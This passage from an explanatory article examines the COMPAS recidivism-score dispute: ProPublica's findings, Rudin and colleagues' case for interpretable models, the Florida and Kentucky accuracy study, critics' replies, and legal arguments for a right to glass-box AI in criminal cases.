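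Without a sound regression, ProPublica can no longer rule out age and criminal record as the explanation for the racial gap in false positive rates. The gap remains, because the rates come from counting people and do not depend on any assumption about age. Someone can object to the gap even if age and record explain all of it, because the people wrongly flagged may still lose their liberty.

To show how racial gaps in error rates can arise, Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. ProPublica found gaps of about 21 and 20 points for COMPAS, so age alone produces roughly half of each. The CORELS rules, which also use prior offenses, have gaps much like those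 of COMPAS.

One possible response is to compare error rates only among people of similar age. Rudin and colleagues mention this option but point out that a policy targeting young people would still affect Black defendants disproportionately.

Rudin and colleagues also disputed one of ProPublica's illustrative pairs. ProPublica compared a white defendant who scored 1 with a Black defendant who scored 6. It reported that the white defendant had three earlier drunk-driving offenses and a battery, while the Black defendant had two earlier misdemeanors. In the county clerk's records, they found only two drunk-driving cases for the white defendant, both from the same day and possibly from one arrest. This weakens the contrast but does not remove it. The more important objection is that age, other questionnaire answers or a data error could explain the two scores, so a few chosen pairs are weak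 evidence about the effect of race.

### Low scores for people with long records

Rudin and colleagues selected their own cases to show that COMPAS scores may often be wrong. Their article lists 17 people with serious criminal records and violence scores from 1 to 4. Six had the lowest possible score of 1. One of the six had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including attempted robbery with a deadly weapon. Another had been charged with attempted murder before the screening and faced new charges, including kidnapping, after it.

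The group argues that missing data can explain a score that looks too high but not one that looks too low. The questionnaire may contain risk factors absent from public records, but only the two age inputs can reduce the score, and the age curve is nearly flat for older people. The group writes that a long criminal record with the lowest score "should be impossible" unless someone entered the inputs incorrectly or left them out.

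That conclusion is too strong, because an older person with a violent past can get a low score without any error. The age curve flattens among older people, but only after it has fallen very low. At 50, the lowest violent score on the fitted curve is about −4.17, while decile 1 in the guide's composite norm group extends up to −2.90. If a man's record added 1.2 points to that lowest score, he would still be in decile 1. The same 1.2 points would move a 25-year-old man from decile 2 to decile 6. A 50-year-old with a long record probably has less room than this, since his first arrest must have come earlier. Broward County's cut points may also differ.

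In its guide, Northpointe calls such cases counterintuitive, says they are more likely among older people who were first arrested at a late age, and advises staff to examine them closely and consider overriding the score. That explanation may not cover someone with 22 arrests. The list does not give ages, so a reader cannot tell which scores are plausible and which probably result from mistakes.

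One defendant charged with kidnapping, who had no earlier charges, received a score of 1 because COMPAS leaves the current offense out of its risk scores. Northpointe says it does this because its research found that a current violent offense does not help to predict later violence in general. A judge who does not know this could assume that the score already reflects the kidnapping charge.

Rudin and colleagues warn that, with more than 100 questions, an error rate of 1 percent could put several wrong answers on almost every form. If errors are independent, though, only about three in four forms with 137 items would contain at least one wrong answer.

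Northpointe objected again in its commentary that most of those items do not enter the risk scores. In their reply, Rudin and colleagues agreed that the violent score uses at most 26 of the 137, not counting the two ages. At the same 1 percent error rate, about one person in four would have a mistake in an item that affects the violent score. Rudin and colleagues also answered that models with far fewer inputs predict about as well, so even 26 items may be more than necessary. Confusion over the number persists in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study from New Mexico that describes COMPAS as combining 137 questions to produce its risk classifications.

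## The argument against secret scores and its critics, 2020 to 2026

According to Rudin and colleagues, a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole because of a wrong entry on his COMPAS form. He noticed the mistake only after the decision, and he could not show that it had changed his score, because the calculation was secret.

If the rule had been public, he would have needed only arithmetic to check his score. Under SLIM's five-line rule, for example, a fifth prior arrest is enough to flag a man of 30. If a clerk recorded that arrest by mistake, the man's lawyer could recalculate the score from the correct count and show the board that the flag was wrong.

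Rudin and colleagues describe this chance to check and contest a score as a form of procedural fairness. They rank it above the statistical definitions that ProPublica and Northpointe fought over because people can debate a model's fairness more easily when they can read it. They also argue that deciding someone's future with an error-prone system is unfair in itself if the person gets no explanation they can verify. This second reason would apply even to a score with no racial gap. But procedural fairness does not settle whether a rule is just. People can read a rule that flags everyone aged 24 or younger and still disagree about whether a court should use it.

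Openness does not prevent errors either. Rudin and colleagues mention a California case in which a typing error led to the release of a person who then committed a murder while on bail. The scoring system was public and very simple. Defendants have good reason to look for mistakes that raise their scores but little reason to report mistakes that lower them, so a public formula mainly protects people like Rodríguez. A prosecutor or court officer also has to check the entries to catch mistakes that make a score too low.

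### State v. Loomis and the judge's problem

In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin defendant argued that the use of a secret score at his sentencing violated his rights to due process and equal protection. The state's supreme court rejected the challenge in 2016, emphasizing that the score was only advisory and that judges could discount it. The court also required presentence reports that contain a COMPAS score to include a written warning that, among other things, the company treats the formula as proprietary and does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

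Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, pointed out the irony that the court relied on the judge to correct the score, when the judge understands the calculation no better than the defense does. Rudin and colleagues expanded on the point in their 2020 reply to commentaries on their article. Suppose a defendant has joined a new drug treatment program that the score does not take into account. A judge who does not know how many points the defendant got for age or criminal record cannot tell how much the program should change the score. She can either ignore the score and decide the case on her own unexplained judgment, or more or less follow it, so that an advisory score determines the outcome.

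A public points table gives the judge that scale. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020), a later study from Rudin's group, suggests that a judge might subtract three points for drug treatment to offset four points for past drug arrests. The data don't establish three as the right number, but the adjustment is at least explicit, so the other side can dispute it.

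### What secrecy pays for

The usual defense of trade secrets is that companies will not invest in a product that anyone can copy. Rudin and colleagues grant that COMPAS took years of theoretical and empirical work, which would normally deserve protection. They answer that academics have always been willing to build models for pretrial release and parole, and can do so at "no cost to the criminal justice system".

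*When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability*, an article from the think tank R Street Institute, reports the opposing view of Levey and Hagemann. They argue that disclosure rules would unfairly undermine trade secrets and competition, and would achieve little because advanced machine learning is opaque anyway. The second argument does not fit COMPAS. According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe's commentary described COMPAS as logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs. An outside statistician could easily understand such a formula.

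"No cost" is too generous, because someone has to pay for the data, local testing and staff training. Wang and colleagues accept that counties may lack the resources to fit their own models and suggest that state agencies hire analysts to do it. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, helped fund both their study and the 2020 article. It also created the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, a public points score that competes with COMPAS.

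The better argument against paying for a secret score is that it is no more accurate than a public one. In 2018, that claim rested heavily on data from Broward County, where the competing rules had been trained on local defendants and COMPAS had not.

### The Florida and Kentucky study

Wang and colleagues used two sets of pretrial data. One covered the 1,954 people in ProPublica's Broward County file for whom they could also compute the PSA. The other covered 250,778 people in Kentucky. They published the final version of their paper online in March 2022 and in print in 2023.

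The study predicted six kinds of new charge (any offense, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanor) within six months and within two years. In Kentucky it counted only charges that ended in a conviction, which reduces the problem of treating an arrest as proof of a crime. The Florida data did not include convictions for later charges, so the study counted any new charge there.

Three of the interpretable methods matter most here. RiskSLIM, a successor to SLIM, produces a short points table that gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Additive Stumps turns each input into several yes-or-no thresholds and gives each threshold a weight. The Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs, and users can view every curve as a graph. The table gives AUCs for new charges within two years:

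| | Any offense, Florida | Any offense, Kentucky | Violent, Florida | Violent, Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model classed as non-interpretable | 0.670 | 0.759 | 0.676 | 0.784 |
| EBM | 0.664 | 0.751 | 0.673 | 0.777 |
| Additive Stumps | 0.651 | 0.748 | 0.665 | 0.770 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.624 | 0.708 | 0.655 | 0.744 |
| PSA | 0.605 | 0.711 | 0.649 | 0.743 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | no scores | not reported | no scores |

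Wang and colleagues conclude that several interpretable models predict as well as black-box models and better than COMPAS or the PSA. The table supports this for EBM and Additive Stumps, but a judge could not calculate either model's predictions by hand. The Additive Stumps model for predicting any new offense in Kentucky has 28 weighted conditions, such as having two or more prior arrests, which has a weight of 0.6762. EBM can have a graph for every input.

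RiskSLIM is much closer to the index-card rules of the group's earlier work, and it performs less well. In Florida it roughly matches COMPAS, since the gap of 0.007 is much smaller than the variation of about 0.02 between rounds of testing. In Kentucky it trails the best model by 0.05 for any offense, and that gap is not chance in data on a quarter of a million people. A court there would have to choose between a rule that fits on an index card and a model that ranks people noticeably better.

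The RiskSLIM rules for any new offense within two years show how short these tables are. In Florida a defendant gets one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more prior misdemeanor charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. In Kentucky the points depend only on prior arrests that led to a conviction, with one point each for reaching two, three and five. Both tables convert the total into a probability in the same way:

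probability = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − score))

A score of 0 means a 12 percent risk, 1 means 27 percent, 2 means 50 percent and 3 means 73 percent. A 25-year-old man with two prior arrests that both led to convictions, a charge last year and no misdemeanors scores 2 in Florida and 1 in Kentucky. At 45, with the same record and another charge in the previous year, he would score 1 in both places. Wang and colleagues write that none of their Kentucky RiskSLIM models uses age, although the ones they print for violent crime and felonies do.

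Wang and colleagues next tested models trained in one state on data from the other. In predicting any offense within two years, every model did worse than the same kind of model trained locally, and for all except EBM the drop in AUC was larger in Kentucky than in Florida. The AUC of Additive Stumps fell from 0.644 to 0.608 in Florida and from 0.747 to 0.653 in Kentucky. EBM's fell from 0.663 to 0.612 in Florida and from 0.750 to 0.704 in Kentucky. They recommend fitting models on data from the places where courts will use them and updating them periodically.

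Their tables also contain a comparison that favors COMPAS. All nine Kentucky models scored below COMPAS's 0.631 on the same outcome in Florida. The best reached 0.619, which could be a tie, but RiskSLIM reached only 0.568. The Kentucky models were at a disadvantage because they were trained to predict convictions and could use only the inputs that both states recorded. Even so, equivant had a point when it objected in 2018 that nobody had tested the simple formulas elsewhere. A county that replaces COMPAS with another state's short rule may get worse predictions.

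The study assessed fairness only in Kentucky because the Florida groups were too small. It checked calibration and compared AUCs between groups. For any offense within two years, RiskSLIM's AUC was 0.705 for Black defendants and 0.708 for white defendants, EBM's was 0.742 and 0.751, and the PSA's was 0.692 and 0.713. RiskSLIM and EBM were also calibrated for both groups, but the PSA's raw score was not calibrated at its highest values, which few people had. For violent offenses, EBM failed the calibration test.

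No model met the criteria for people recorded as neither Black nor white, about 2.5 percent of the sample. The study also left out the gap in false positive rates, the measure at the center of the COMPAS dispute. Wang and colleagues rejected a closely related criterion because it requires judging whether criminal records are themselves racially biased. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a short public rule would satisfy ProPublica.

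### The critics and the replies

The journal that published *The Age of Secrecy* also published six commentaries. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza wrote in Northpointe's commentary that every agency using the company's tools "already has full access" to the risk variables, logic and scoring processes. Rudin and colleagues replied that the agency is not the person being scored. If Northpointe is right about the agencies, its secrecy mainly keeps this information from defendants, who have the strongest motive to find an error that hurts them.

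Northpointe also argued that COMPAS contains many scores for different purposes, each based on criminological theory. Rudin and colleagues answered that the data do not support models built on this theory any better than models built without theory. They added that the theory may be out of date, because the relationship between age and crime has changed in many parts of the country.

The two sides moved closer on secrecy. Rudin and colleagues reported in 2020 that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under patent, and called this "a big change". A patent would let defendants read the formula while the company kept its commercial rights. But Wang and colleagues still wrote in the 2022 version of their paper that the full models were not available.

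Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, questioned whether simple models serve fairness at all. She argued, among other things, that simplicity may come at the expense of other kinds of fairness. Rudin and colleagues replied that the Rashomon set may include a model that is both simple and fair. Such a model can be hard to produce. In later work from Rudin's group, Wang and colleagues did not try to make their models fairer, because most techniques for doing so require changes that make a model unreadable. They wrote that making models both fair and readable would require new algorithms.

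Chouldechova also argued that bias from unrepresentative data "may be no easier to detect with a simple model". She cited studies of a health care algorithm and of commercial face analysis software, in which simple statistics were enough to expose unfairness. Rudin and colleagues replied that ProPublica might never have written its article if everyone had known COMPAS to be a simple function of age and criminal record. That may be true, but Chouldechova's point still holds, because ProPublica found the gap in false positive rates by counting people, without the formula, and a readable rule that counts arrests does not show which arrests reflect heavier policing. Rudin and colleagues make a stronger argument when they add that readable models have other uses, such as catching typing errors.

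Shawn Bushway of the RAND Corporation worried that scores built on age and criminal record don't reflect change, because someone who completes a reentry program still has the same criminal record. Rudin and her colleagues agreed, and said they had never wanted decisions to depend only on those two facts. They would include program data where reliable records exist and otherwise leave the adjustment to the judge. One safeguard they describe would let judges lower the statistical estimate for mitigating facts but never raise it.

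COMPAS asks about things that people can change, such as work. Greg Ridgeway of the University of Pennsylvania objected that Rudin's group had neglected the role of COMPAS in assessing needs. Rudin and her colleagues replied that they doubted whether needs assessment requires so many private details. A Wisconsin version of the form asks for the criminal history of family members, who are not being assessed. Rudin's group suggested that less direct questions, such as whether the person might benefit from drug treatment, could work as well.

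The Computing Community Consortium, an American group of computing researchers, says in its *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) that data on employment, family and education may help to recommend services but should never justify detention or closer supervision. That principle would rule out using the COMPAS violence score in detention decisions, since Vocation/Education is one of its inputs.

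Sarah Desmarais of North Carolina State University thought COMPAS was getting too much attention, since its flaws were obvious and less flawed alternatives existed. Rudin and colleagues answered that the point was obvious to criminologists but not to the many computer scientists who studied fairness after ProPublica's article and rarely considered transparency. Her objection does limit how many tools the argument against secrecy applies to. Garrett and Rudin (2024) acknowledge in *The Right to a Glass Box* that government agencies develop most of the hundreds of risk tools in use, and that the vast majority are not black boxes.

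Outside the journal, Barabas and colleagues went further, arguing in 2019 that courts should not use risk scores even for pretrial release, mainly because of unfairness and poor data. Rudin and colleagues disagreed. They wrote that without scores, judges would make their own black-box decisions that are "even more biased, inconsistent, and unfair", and that nobody can correct a judge as uniformly as they can correct a formula.

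This reply depends on judges deciding better with scores than without them, which better predictions alone do not establish. Garrett and Rudin note that judges commonly do not follow the recommendations. Wang and colleagues describe Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, where the PSA seemed to widen the racial gap in pretrial release even though it was public and readable. Within each county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release, but judges in different counties applied the scores differently, and white defendants benefited more overall. By 2024 Rudin's position had softened. She and Garrett wrote that if courts use AI, it should be interpretable, but that they were not suggesting courts necessarily should use it.

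### A right to a glass box

Garrett, who had criticized the *Loomis* decision in a commentary, later developed the legal argument with Rudin. Garrett and Rudin (2023) called for court rulings and laws that protect a right to interpretable AI in forensic work. In a longer article the next year, they extended the claim to all criminal cases.

They call an interpretable model a glass box and distinguish it from a transparent one. A transparent model has a published formula, which may still be too complicated to follow. An interpretable model lets people see how it reached a particular result, although outsiders may lack the full model needed to test it. If Northpointe's description of COMPAS is accurate, the model mainly lacks transparency. Publishing its weights would probably make it interpretable as well.

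Garrett and Rudin argue that judges tolerate secrecy because they believe black boxes are more accurate. Without that advantage, the government has little to weigh against a defendant's rights. They would therefore require the government to justify any black box in a criminal case, citing due process, equal protection and the rules for expert evidence.

The courts that Garrett and Rudin discuss have ruled both for and against disclosure. A federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of its software for analyzing DNA mixtures. Concerns about accuracy then emerged, and the software went out of use. A New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure of another DNA program's code in 2021, and in 2023 another panel required prosecutors to give the defense details of a facial recognition search. But a Pennsylvania court refused access to DNA software, reasoning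 that the company could not market it if it were available for free. All of these cases concern evidence that someone committed a crime. *Loomis* is the most prominent ruling on risk scores that Garrett and Rudin cite, and it went against disclosure.

They also wrote that no law or bill in the United States had yet required open or glass box AI. They contrasted this with Europe, where a 2016 directive limits the use of AI in criminal cases and the AI Act would add stricter rules for high-stakes systems. In July 2025, The Regulatory Review's *The Dangers of AI in the Courtroom* still described Garrett and Rudin as calling for national and local regulation.

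Garrett and Rudin have also made their case to the federal government. *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, which they wrote with Carriquiry and four other researchers, addresses the rights of defendants and responds to a request for input from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. In *Letter to White House*, Garrett and Rudin write that "nothing will be lost" by requiring transparency. Publishing a formula does not reduce its accuracy, since the predictions stay the same. But requiring every formula to fit on an index card would lose some accuracy, as the Kentucky results show.

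COMPAS remained in use while this argument went on. Wang and colleagues listed Florida, Michigan, Wisconsin, Wyoming and New Mexico among the places that used it. In 2024 Garrett and Rudin still described it as a proprietary black box. The 2026 validation study from Bernalillo County examined its use in a New Mexico jail.
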